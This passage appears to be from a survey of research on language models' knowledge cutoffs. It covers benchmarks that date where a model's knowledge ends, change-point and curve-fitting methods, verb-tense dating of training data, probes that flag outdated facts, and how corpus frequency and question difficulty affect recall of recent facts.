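A model can also state the year given in its prompt without adjusting its verb tenses to match. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small OLMo 2 model with the current year in its system prompt, then replaced that year with 351 others between 1900 and 2250. When asked for the current year, the model gave the new one 94.6% of the time. Its choice of verb tense, such as "was" or "is" after "In 2015 there", matched the new year in only 1.7% of cases. The experiment did not measure whether its factual answers changed. That a model can repeat the year in its prompt is therefore weak evidence that it will choose facts from that year.

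*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* examines how a year in the prompt affects which fact a model recalls, using four models with 7–8 billion parameters. The prompts had the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The researchers blocked the flow of information from the year to specific later words and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They found that the year affects the answer mainly in two ways. It changes how the model represents the subject's name, and it directly affects the representation of the prompt's last word, where the model predicts the answer.

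To test the first route, the researchers took the model's internal state at the end of the name in a prompt about one year and copied it into the same prompt about another year. This made the first year's answer more likely and the second year's less likely, and had little effect on answers from other years. When only the two routes were left open, the models kept 69–90% of the year's usual effect. The study covers only facts that a model answered correctly for at least two different years, so it explains successful recall but not how often recall succeeds.

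The route through the name works only if the year comes before the name, because these models process text from left to right. KairosQA's template for awards begins "In {year}, who received", but its question about the Hornets ends with the year. The route through the name accounted for 64–75% of the two routes' combined effect for questions about positions held, but only 20–46% for sports teams. Putting the year last could therefore lower scores more for some relations than for others. The researchers did not test other word orders, but someone using KairosQA could ask each question both ways and compare the two year curves.

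## Locating the end of a model's knowledge

To find the month when a model's knowledge ends, researchers ask about single events that nobody could have predicted, such as a death or the score of a match. Apart from lucky guesses, a correct answer means that the model learned from something written after the event. A lasting fall in accuracy shows roughly where that learning stops. Questions about coaches and office-holders are poorly suited to this purpose. If a team keeps its coach for four years, a model whose training data ended in the first year can still name the right person in the fourth.

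### A test built from news events

To build *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. The language model DeepSeek-V3 turned the articles into some 8,400 candidate questions. The researchers checked these by hand and rejected any that a model could answer without the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They kept 1,713 questions, or about seven for each week. A typical question asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. Four British outlets supplied 65% of the questions, so a model trained on little British news could look less up to date than it is.

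The prompt tells the model to answer briefly, without speculating, and to write "I don't know" if necessary. DeepSeek-V3 then compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points, where 1 means partial overlap. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two people, but it does make mistakes. For example, if a model is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and replies that he is still alive, the grader may accept this as reasonable, although Foreman died in March 2025.

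### Finding the break in the scores

Individual scores jump between 0 and 2, so the eye is a poor guide to where a decline begins. Pęzik and colleagues use a change-point algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which divides a series into segments with different averages. They describe its cost function only in words. For shifts in an average, the usual choice is to find the division that minimises

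Σ (yₜ − ȳₛ)² + βm

where yₜ is the score at position t, ȳₛ is the average of the segment containing it, m is the number of breaks, and β is a penalty for each break. Without the penalty, the best division would put almost every score in a segment of its own. PELT finds the exact minimum without trying every division, because it discards break points that can no longer belong to the best solution.

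Suppose a model's average scores over nine months are 1.3, 1.1, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.2. The best division with each number of breaks is:

| Breaks | Position | Squared error | Total cost, β = 0.1 | Total cost, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | After month 6 | 0.195 | 0.295 | 0.395 |
| 2 | After months 3 and 6 | 0.060 | 0.260 | 0.460 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the algorithm finds two breaks, a gentle decline and the steep fall after month 6. With 0.2, it finds only the steep fall. Whether the gentle decline counts as a break depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. The formula also assumes that scores change in sudden steps. If a model's scores fade over a year, the algorithm still has to place one or more steps somewhere along the slope.

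### Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B

xAI's Grok 4 comes close to the ideal case. It averaged 1.67 points until 18 November 2024, where PELT placed the first break, and a second followed on 1 January 2025. xAI's declared cutoff is November 2024.

The average for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at a first break in February 2023, and then to 0.05 at a second break in December 2024. The second break is a month before the declared cutoff of January 2025, which Anthropic's later table lists as the reliable cutoff.

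For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the only break came in September 2023, when its average fell from 0.72 to 0.19. Pęzik and colleagues give OpenAI's declared cutoff as July 2024, while other accounts give June, so the break came at least nine months before either date. On the online leaderboard for the same test, Pęzik and colleagues now put the break in August 2023.

The leaderboard's yearly averages help explain that gap. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.79 on events from 2022, 0.46 for 2023, 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. The scores fell over several years, and PELT placed its single changepoint partway through the decline. The score for 2024 is slightly higher than for 2025, as one would expect if the training data extended into mid-2024 but the model learned little from the last months.

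The leaderboard also covers some later models, though none released in 2026:

| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected breaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 September 2024 | June and October 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022 and January 2025 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | None | February 2023 and September 2024 |

Claude Opus 4.5's knowledge also faded gradually. The model's monthly averages from January to May 2025 were 1.09, 0.62, 0.21, 0.46 and 0.14, so its knowledge included some events after the detected break.

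The detected date also depends on model size. Meta declared a cutoff of December 2023 for both Llama 3.1 models tested, but the last break was in March 2023 for the 8-billion-weight model and in September 2023 for the 70-billion-weight one. Google's two Gemma 3 models also share a declared cutoff, but their last breaks are four months apart. If the models in each pair trained on text from the same period, the smaller one learned less from it. A detected break is therefore better read as the end of what a model reliably learned than as the end of its data.

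### Two training phases or thinner coverage

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's first break, in February 2023, may mark the end of an initial phase of training, followed by further training on a limited amount of newer text. Their own results make it doubtful that a phase ended then. Of the 35 models they tested, 11 models from nine developers had their first break on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have all ended a training phase within the same fortnight.

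The test may be part of the explanation. Most models on the leaderboard dip in August 2021 and recover the next month. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, fell from 1.34 to 0.79 and then rose to 1.39. No training phase ends and restarts like that, so the August questions were probably harder. March 2023 seems to have been another hard month, since even Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 1.71 to 1.11. But Gemini 3 Pro, which has a later cutoff than most of the 11 models, did as well on 2023 as on 2022. That fits a second explanation, that the older models' training data contained less text about 2023.

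Claude Sonnet 4's scores after its first break are better evidence of a later phase. They averaged 0.66 for April to June 2024 and 1.11 for September to November. If coverage had thinned steadily, the average would have fallen further. The autumn questions don't seem to have been easier, because Kimi K2's average fell from 1.34 to 1.11 over the same months. Extra training on recent text could explain Claude's rise, but this reading is tentative because there are only about 30 questions a month. Anthropic has the records that would settle the question.

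### Refusals

Developers often train models to decline questions about recent events. Because a refusal earns no points, this can produce a break even where the model has learned the facts. Pęzik and colleagues therefore report the refusal rate for each segment. If refusals always score zero, dividing the average score by the share of questions answered gives the average for the answers alone:

| Model and period | Average score | Refused | Average when answered |
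|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | About 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, to September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, after September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |

By this calculation, more frequent refusals explain all of Claude Sonnet 4's first drop. When it did answer, it was as accurate about 2023 and 2024 as about earlier years. It may have known fewer of the later facts and recognised that it didn't know them, or it may have become more cautious about recent events regardless of what it knew. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, became much less accurate when it did answer.

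Forbidding refusals is one way to separate caution from ignorance. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinCutBench*, using multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public in a known month. They also asked the questions from January to September 2026 with "I don't know" as a fifth option. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to choose one of the four answers, it was right 53.8% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. With the fifth option, it chose "I don't know" 96.4% of the time and the right answer only 3.5% of the time.

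If Astra guessed at random when it didn't know an answer, its forced-choice score means that it knew about 38% of the answers. A test that accepts refusals would have missed nearly all of that knowledge. The refusals still matter to anyone who plans to use Astra without a search tool, because it will rarely answer a question about 2026.

### Fitting a gradual decline

FinCutBench has 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, half about the Chinese market and half about the American one. In place of PELT's steps, Li and colleagues fit a curve with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. If S is the last month of the high plateau and B is the first month of the low one, the fitted accuracy in a month t between them is

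low + (high − low) × (B − t) / (B − S)

With plateaus at 60% and 30%, a decline from January to April would pass through 50% in February and 40% in March. A program tries every allowed pair of start and end months for the decline and keeps the pair with the smallest squared error. The reported boundary is B, the month the decline ends.

| Model | Declared knowledge cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|
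| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the boundary matches Anthropic's reliable cutoff, which is five months before the model's training data cutoff of July 2025. The two GPT models' knowledge of financial facts extended past their declared cutoff dates. This is plausible for Astra, since OpenAI has disclosed that some of Astra's training data dates from as late as 6 August 2026.

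These dates are late because they mark the end of the decline. Claude Haiku 5.5 began to decline in October 2025, eight months before its June 2026 boundary, so that boundary does not guarantee good answers about spring 2026. The boundary also varied by subject, falling in March 2026 for the movements of whole markets, June for industry news and August for economic policy.

To test how stable the dates are, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the questions. Astra's boundary was within a month of June 2026 every time. Claude Haiku 4.5's varied more, with a central range from July 2024 to April 2025. They also gave the questions to four older models that could not have known the answers. Between the first and last four months of Astra's test period, Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 points and the older models' by 3.9, so harder questions explain very little of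 Astra's decline. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the corresponding falls were 10.1 points for Gemini and 3.9 for the older models, so harder questions may explain a good part of its decline.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) uses a simpler rule. It gives each model a month and asks 20 times for the market outcome that followed. The effective cutoff is the last month for which the model's recall rate is above 0.1. The paper assigns no cutoff to three small models because they gave answers for every period and were right no more often than chance.

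The other 12 models had measured cutoffs between December 2023 and October 2025. Seven of these models also had official cutoffs. Five of the seven measured cutoffs were earlier than the official date, one matched it, and one was a month later. GPT-5.5's was six months early, and those of Google's two Gemini 2.5 models were seven to eight months early. LLMLagBench found a similar gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its last break in June 2024 and a declared cutoff of January 2025. The two methods use different questions and scoring, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's knowledge probably thinned out well before its declared cutoff.

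They agree less well on other models. Jia puts Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff in October 2024, four months before FinCutBench does. The threshold may explain part of this gap, although varying it between 0.05 and 0.2 moved the date by at most a month for nine of the 12 models. The subject of the questions can matter much more. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) places Llama 3.3 70B's boundary on financial facts ten quarters before its reported cutoff of December 2023. On LLMLagBench's general news, the model's last break was only three months before that date.

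### Dating the training data by verb tense

Verb tense can date a model's training data without testing any facts. People write about 1960 in the past tense and 2060 in the future tense, and the change between them falls near the year of writing. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave base models the prompt "In 1960 there" and the same prompt with other years. For each year, they compared the total probability of "was" and "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" and "will". Their estimate is the first year for which the present and future verbs have the higher total. For example, if the past verbs totaled 0.55 and the present and future verbs 0.40 for 2022, but 0.44 and 0.49 for 2023, the estimate would be 2023.

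Across 13 base models, the estimate was wrong by 0.85 years on average. It was too early for eight models, too late for one and right for four. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but also placed the end of OLMo 2 7B's knowledge in January 2029. The perplexity method, which finds the version of Wikipedia that a model predicts best, had an average error of 2.71 years on the same models.

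These averages are a weak test, because all 13 models have training data ending in either 2020 or 2023. Always answering "2023" would give an average error of only 1.15 years. More impressively, the verb-tense test separated the two groups, giving 2019 or 2020 for every model whose data ended in 2020 and between 2021 and 2024 for the rest.

The comparison with the perplexity method also depends on which date is treated as correct. Van Adrichem and colleagues measure both errors from the end of the training data, but the perplexity method estimates the effective cutoff. Its estimate of June 2019 for RedPajama counts as a four-year error, although the Wikipedia copies in that model's training data are concentrated around that time. Much of the 2.71 years may therefore be a real difference between the effective cutoff and the end of the training data.

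The verb-tense test is therefore the better choice for a researcher who needs to know when an undocumented model's data ends and can read the model's probabilities. The test does not show that the model knows much about the estimated year, and a relatively small amount of text can change the estimate. OLMo 2 7B's estimate went from 2022 to 2024 after the second, smaller stage of its pre-training.

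### What models report about themselves

Asking the model is the easiest way to get a cutoff date, but the answers are unreliable. In Pęzik and colleagues' tests, Grok 4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year before both its declared cutoff and its first detected break. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its detected break. GPT-4o's answer of October 2023 was right by both measures. Llama 3.1 70B gave Meta's official date of December 2023, three months after its last detected break.

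Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models for the current year. Before instruction tuning, the answers varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Afterwards, the models answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the tuning examples, a small OLMo 2 model answered 2223 instead. The year a model gives therefore depends heavily on the examples used in the last stages of training, and its stated cutoff may too.

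Some models may also give another model's cutoff date as their own. Both GPT-OSS models and OpenChat 3.5, which is from another developer, give September 2021. That was the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, and text written by or about GPT-3.5 is common on the web.

Asking a model whether it knows particular facts does not reliably show where its knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* compared what models claimed to know about finance with what they could answer. The claims and the answers could end at very different dates, and the claims were particularly unreliable for exact figures, even when the model could pick out the correct value.

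### Signals of outdated answers inside a model

A cutoff date does not show which older facts have since expired. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for that information in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while producing an answer. They used 1,342 facts from Wikidata about heads of government, head coaches, company chairs and owners. A fact counts as changed if its answer in April 2026 differs from its answer at the model's cutoff. The Hornets' coach would count as changed for a model with a 2023 cutoff but not for one with a late 2024 cutoff.

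They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the hidden states for 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, because a question about 2026 is more likely to concern a changed fact than one about 2015, and the probe could otherwise have succeeded from the year alone. In six instruction-tuned models, the probe ranked a random changed fact above a random unchanged one 80–93% of the time. A model can be just as confident about a coach who has left as about a current one, and methods based on the model's confidence or on signs of correctness averaged 49–56%, close to chance.

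A model cannot learn of a change that happened after its training data ended, so the probe more plausibly picks up features that make a change likely, such as how often an office changes hands. Elbadry and colleagues tested this by applying the random-change formula that Cho and Garcia-Molina used for databases to each fact's past rate of change. For facts with at least one earlier change, the formula ranked 71% of pairs correctly and the probe 91%. Past turnover is therefore useful for prediction, but the hidden states contain additional information.

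Another of their tests used facts that changed between two models' cutoffs. When both models were asked the same question, the one with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score in at least 97.5% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each model's probe was trained separately and their scores may not be on the same scale.

The probe cannot locate an unknown cutoff, since the researchers need that date to label the training examples. It is more useful for deciding which answers to check. In a simulation where 20% of the questions were looked up, the probe caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the formula based on past changes and 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty. The probe worked less well on facts that seldom appear with dates in a large sample of training text. The largest model in the study had nine billion weights.

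## Corpus frequency: recent facts have had less time to be written about

Models do worse on the last years before their cutoff, probably in part because people had written less about recent facts by the time the training data ended. Reports that name a new coach begin with his appointment, and more accumulate each month he stays in the job.

### A worked example

Suppose a basketball team kept one coach for 48 months, from July 2020 to June 2024, and then replaced him. The training data end in December 2024, when the new coach has had the job for six months. If 100 web pages a month name the team's current coach, the data contain 4,800 pages naming the former coach and 600 naming the new one. A model that reproduced those proportions would name the former coach 89% of the time when asked who coaches the team, with no date given.

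At equal rates of coverage, the new coach would need four years to accumulate as many mentions as the former one. Charles Lee of the Charlotte Hornets would need nearly seven, the combined length of Steve Clifford's two spells as coach. Equal coverage is a simplification, though. An appointment usually brings a burst of articles about the new coach, but writers go on mentioning the former one, and crawls bring in extra copies of older pages.

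Dates in the text can weaken the effect. The table shows what the model could draw on if every page named the month and year it describes:

| Pages | Former coach | New coach |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, ignoring dates | 4,800 | 600 |
| Pages that name 2023 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Pages that name 2024 | 600 | 600 |
| Pages that name a month from July to December 2024 | 0 | 600 |

For a question about 2024, the evidence is evenly split, and for a question about December 2024, it all favours the new coach. But few sentences name their year, as the 2.1% in CustomNews suggests. If one page in ten named its date, the model would have 60 pages linking each man with 2024, plus 4,320 undated pages for the former coach and 540 for the new one.

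Recent years may also appear less often in the training text than earlier ones. For instance, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the most common years in OLMo 2's two training mixes were 2008 and 2010. A model trained on those mixes has had more training in connecting facts with 2008 than with 2023, so naming a recent year in a question may help less than naming an older one. However, after the first stage of training, the two OLMo 2 models' answers about the current year averaged 2015 and 2016, so the models were not simply repeating the most common year at that stage, which was 2008.

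### Signs of accumulation in real text

Zhao and colleagues suspected that facts from recent years appeared less often in Llama 2's training data. Fabre and colleagues suggest that their shuffled model does best on older years because of repetition across crawls. Neither team reports how often the facts appear.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 16,501 questions from systematic reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question. To count mentions, they searched for each review's title in Dolma, an open training corpus. The average number of matches was highest for the earliest reviews and fell almost steadily with the year of publication. Five language models also had lower average scores on questions from reviews published in every year after 2016 than in any year before it. The models' cutoffs could explain a drop in 2023 and 2024, but not the earlier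 decline.

These counts are consistent with mentions accumulating over time, but they compare different reviews. Some early reviews may have more mentions because they covered more common treatments. Following one review through successive snapshots would be a more direct test. A title search also can't distinguish between versions of a review that kept its title when it was updated, even if its conclusion changed.

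Results were mixed on 512 questions for which a later review had reached a different verdict from an earlier one. OLMo 2's answers matched the latest verdicts better than the outdated ones, with F1 scores of 33.2 and 29.3 out of 100. GPT-4o's answers matched the outdated verdicts better, scoring 34.1 on those and 31.1 on the latest. Vladika and colleagues used Dolma as OLMo 2's training corpus, but Van Adrichem's team lists a different collection, olmo-mix, as the model's first-stage data, so the Dolma counts may only approximate those in the actual training data.

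Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied competing answers in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They collected 8,746 cases from Wikidata in which one office-holder, coach or company head directly succeeded another. The earlier person had to have served for a minimum time, so that his or her name could become established in the training text. They then used four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights to score both names, first without a date and then with a date from the successor's term.

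Without a date, the models favoured the earlier name in 53–54% of cases. This lead is much smaller than 8 to 1 might suggest, but the changes date from 2010 to 2024, and someone appointed in 2010 has had many years to accumulate mentions. The timing of one type of error is more telling. Sometimes the models had learned the newer name but favoured the older one until the prompt included a date, and for three of the four models this was most common for changes in 2020 and 2021. Accumulation would produce such a peak, because after an early change the successor has had time to catch up in mentions, and after a very late one the model may not have learned the successor's name at all.

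Hossain and colleagues did not count mentions, so they treat the pattern as an association. This kind of conflict occurred in only 4–10% of the cases in which the model could produce the newer name. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer name in 61–81% of the conflicts, but they had selected those conflicts because a dated prompt favoured the newer name. The figure therefore does not show that adding a date would correct most outdated answers.

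### How frequency affects recall

Accumulation matters only if models recall frequent facts better than rare ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, provided early large-scale evidence that they do. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. On a set of trivia questions, BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

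That is roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. At the same rate, an eightfold advantage would add about nine points. This rate comes from comparing separate facts, though, so it doesn't account for competition between an old and a new answer to the same question.

Frequent facts might just be easier, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They grouped questions by number of relevant documents, took 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to them from the C4 corpus, about 30% of the text. They then trained a model of 4.8 billion weights on what remained and compared it with one trained on the full corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, which both models mostly got wrong. The model trained on the reduced corpus also trained for 30% fewer steps, which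 may account for part of the loss, but the experiment is still good evidence that frequency affects recall directly.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that a fact's estimated frequency in the corpus strongly predicted recall across languages. The link appeared early in training and grew stronger over six checkpoints.

#### How many exposures a fact needs

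Researchers can control the number of exposures exactly by inventing facts and inserting them into the training text. In *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and reached the recall levels studied after about 10 to 100 exposures. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million weights improved rapidly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

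These figures suggest that the 8 to 1 ratio matters in different ways for famous and obscure teams:

| Pages per month | Former coach, 48 months | New coach, 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 6 |
| 10 | 480 | 60 |
| 100 | 4,800 | 600 |

With one page a month, the model may learn the former coach and never learn the new one. With 100 pages a month, it has probably seen enough to learn both, and the remaining problem is which name it gives by default. A date in the question can help the model choose between two names it has learned, but can't help it give a name it never learned.

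The exact numbers will vary with the model and the text. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats recall as a curve that depends on the number of encounters with a fact. It doesn't set a point at which the fact counts as learned, because a model may answer correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at the next.

#### Thresholds

In some experiments, models recalled almost none of the facts they had seen thousands of times. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the mixture, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training did not remove the threshold. A smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times in a mixture that was 20% biographies, and its accuracy stayed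 near zero.

Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model can store only so much, and training favours whatever reduces its prediction errors most. A fact that makes up a tiny share of the text may not be worth the space. They derive a threshold frequency for a single fact,

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where M is the size of the model and α describes how quickly its loss on web text falls as it grows. They predicted an exponent of about 1.28 and measured 1.15. With the measured value, a model would have to be about six times larger to learn a fact that is eight times rarer.

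The threshold applies to a fact's share of the training text, so adding older snapshots can push the new coach's share below it even if every page naming him stays in. Training longer on the same mixture does not change that share.

Gu's team expects the jump to be less visible in real text, where facts vary in difficulty. An average over many facts with different thresholds would look smooth. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a smooth relationship when they asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They fitted the formula

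quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The α here is a fitted constant, unrelated to the one in the threshold formula. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. A tenfold increase in works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08, compared with about 0.22 for a tenfold increase in size among Meta's Llama models. But a topic with more publications also has more separate facts to learn, so the 0.08 probably understates the effect of repeating a single fact.

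If larger models have lower thresholds, their scores should fall less on recent questions. The evidence is mixed. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* found a smaller decline for recent decades in several larger models. On KairosQA, larger models in the same family scored higher in every year, but their scores declined just as much as those of smaller models.

#### Frequent facts and the order of training

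The frequency of other facts matters too. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and saw three phases. The models first learned which answers were common overall, such as popular employers. They then stopped improving for a time while they developed the internal connections needed to look up a fact from a name. Only afterwards did they learn which answer belonged to which person.

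The pause lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. It was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the models could build those connections from the people who appeared often. But the models took longer to learn about the people who appeared least. A model may therefore use connections it built while learning about famous coaches to learn about a new coach with little coverage, and still learn about the new coach later than most others.

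In a further experiment, Zucchet and colleagues took models that had finished training on one set of people and trained them on a new set. Knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Counting mentions over the whole corpus doesn't capture such effects, because they depend on when the model sees each fact.

The people in the invented biographies never change jobs, so the experiments show how models learn unchanging facts but provide little evidence about how much text a new answer needs to displace an old one.

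### Page views as a stand-in for frequency

Most studies of real facts use popularity as a proxy for corpus frequency because the training data are private or too large to search. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views. It introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions on subjects from the famous to the obscure, and found that models did better on subjects with more views. The correlation was about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 and about 0.1 for a much smaller model. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 answered 19% correctly, and a model with 6 billion weights answered about 15% correctly.

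On TAQA, Zhao's team found that Llama 2's scores for 2022 also rose with page views. Further training toward 2022 helped most on popular subjects, probably because the model had already learned more about them.

#### Popularity on KairosQA

Fabre and colleagues divided the KairosQA questions about 2024 by the popularity of their subjects and tested their final chronologically trained model. It wrote its own answers:

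| Popularity of subject | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Most popular 10% | About 0.40 |
| 30–40% band | 0.17 |
| Least popular 50% | 0.10–0.15 |

Even the less popular subjects in KairosQA are fairly well known. Its 25th-percentile subject has a popularity of 27,277, more than four times the 75th percentile for the Wikidata subjects. The model could well score even lower on typical Wikidata subjects.

Fabre's team reports similar trends for other years, so the model also seems to know less about unpopular subjects when the facts are older. This gap therefore does not show that popularity keeps knowledge fresh. To measure an effect on freshness, a researcher would have to compare how much the score falls between, say, 2020 and 2024 within each popularity band. The bands may also contain different types of question. If famous prizes fill the top band and footballers the lower ones, part of the gap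 comes from that difference.

#### What page views leave out

Page views measure how often people read an article, which can differ from how much text about its subject a model learns from. A television series can send millions of people to an article about a minor historical figure without adding much text about him to the web. A long-serving local official may get few page views but appear in thousands of council documents. Mallen's team chose page views partly because they are easy to collect, and reported that they matched the team's intuition. Gu's team also used page views, and stated as an assumption that they are linked to frequency.

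A bigger problem for freshness is that page views measure only the subject's popularity. The Hornets have the same score whether the answer is Borrego, Clifford or Lee, so the score can't reflect an 8 to 1 ratio between two of them. The KairosQA paper describes the measure in an appendix as a proxy for how often the answer appears in the training data, but uses it to rank subjects.

Zhao's team averaged page views from 2016 to 2023, a period that runs past Llama 2's cutoff. An appointment or a scandal can bring readers to a page, so views from after the cutoff may make a subject look popular when the model's training data contain very little about it. Using only monthly views up to the cutoff would avoid this, but would still measure readership rather than how often the subject appears in the training data.

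### Counting subjects and answers together

When the training corpus is open, a researcher can count the documents that mention both the subject and a particular answer. For the Hornets, this gives a count for each coach in each time slice. The researcher can then add up each coach's counts through the end of the training data and calculate the ratio of the old answer to the new one, which page views cannot provide.

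Kandpal's team showed why the count should include only documents that name both the subject and the answer. Counts of the subject alone or the answer alone also predicted accuracy overall, but not for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. The Hornets may appear in a million documents, but the relevant count is the number that also name Lee.

Many documents that mention both names don't state the fact. When Kandpal's team checked one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were of no use. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* suggests this may be one reason models seem to need more exposures in studies of real text than in experiments with invented facts.

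Facts that change are also harder to count, because a report that Lee has replaced Clifford adds one to both men's counts. Later articles may add to Clifford's count by calling him the "former Hornets coach", even though this supports the new answer more than the old one. Suppose the raw counts are 4,000 for Clifford and 1,000 for Lee. If a sample shows that half of Clifford's documents describe Clifford as the current coach and 80% of Lee's describe Lee that way, the ratio falls from 4:1 to 2.5:1. Old pages in recent slices can inflate Clifford's count further.

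Searches for exact names also miss relevant documents and return irrelevant ones. A report may refer only to "Lee" or "the team", and many people are called Charles Lee. To address this, *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled every mention of a person, place or organisation in English Wikipedia. It combined links added by editors with software that identifies which entity a name refers to and what words such as "the team" stand for. More than 97% of the passages retrieved using these labels were about the right entity, compared with as few as 27% for searches by name.

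The main steps of labelling 3.6 billion tokens took eight high-end processors five days. At that rate, the same machines would need about nine and a half years to label the 2.5 trillion tokens used to train each of Fabre's models. Counting mentions for a few hundred questions is more practical, especially if the researcher first searches for documents by name and then labels only the matches. *LMEnt* covers a single copy of Wikipedia, so it cannot be used to measure how counts grow from one slice to the next.

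For closed models, counts from an open corpus may be a reasonable substitute. Kandpal's team ranked trivia questions by their number of relevant documents in five corpora, and the rankings correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.97). The agreement is probably weaker for recent facts, because a corpus that ends in 2023 has no pages about an appointment in 2024.

Even exact counts would not fully predict a model's answers. Gottesman and colleagues trained models on their labelled text and saved frequent checkpoints. Between checkpoints, the models both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than the rare ones. They learned facts better when the text named the people and places explicitly, so a model may learn less from a page that calls Lee only "the new coach" than from one that gives his full name.

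## Question difficulty and answers that can be guessed

A model can score very differently on questions about two facts that appear equally often in its training corpus. Some questions are intrinsically hard, so models often get them wrong even when the facts are years old, while others have answers that a model can guess.

A question is harder when its subject is obscure, when it has many plausible answers, or when its wording is ambiguous. For example, "What was US inflation in June 2023?" could refer to inflation with or without food and energy, over a month or a year, and as first published or later revised. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?* that language models often blend first figures with revisions, and one period's figures with those of neighbouring periods.

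Guessability is the chance of answering correctly without having learned the particular fact. It can vary independently of difficulty. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of asking who won the 2025 US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula. A model that has never read about the match has a 50% chance of being right. It would have almost no chance of guessing the exact score, which appears in the same match reports.

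If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, its score is

s = k + (1 − k) × g

A year curve can therefore rise or fall because g changes, even if k is the same in every year.

### Three ways to guess correctly

A model can correctly answer a question about a period after its training data end because the previous answer still holds. Suppose the data end in December 2023, and the model knows who coached every basketball team then. If 25% of the teams change coach in 2024, its old answers will be right for 75% of teams at the end of that year. If only 5% do, its old answers will be right for 95%. The model has learned nothing about 2024 in either case, but its accuracy curve makes it look much fresher when few coaches leave.

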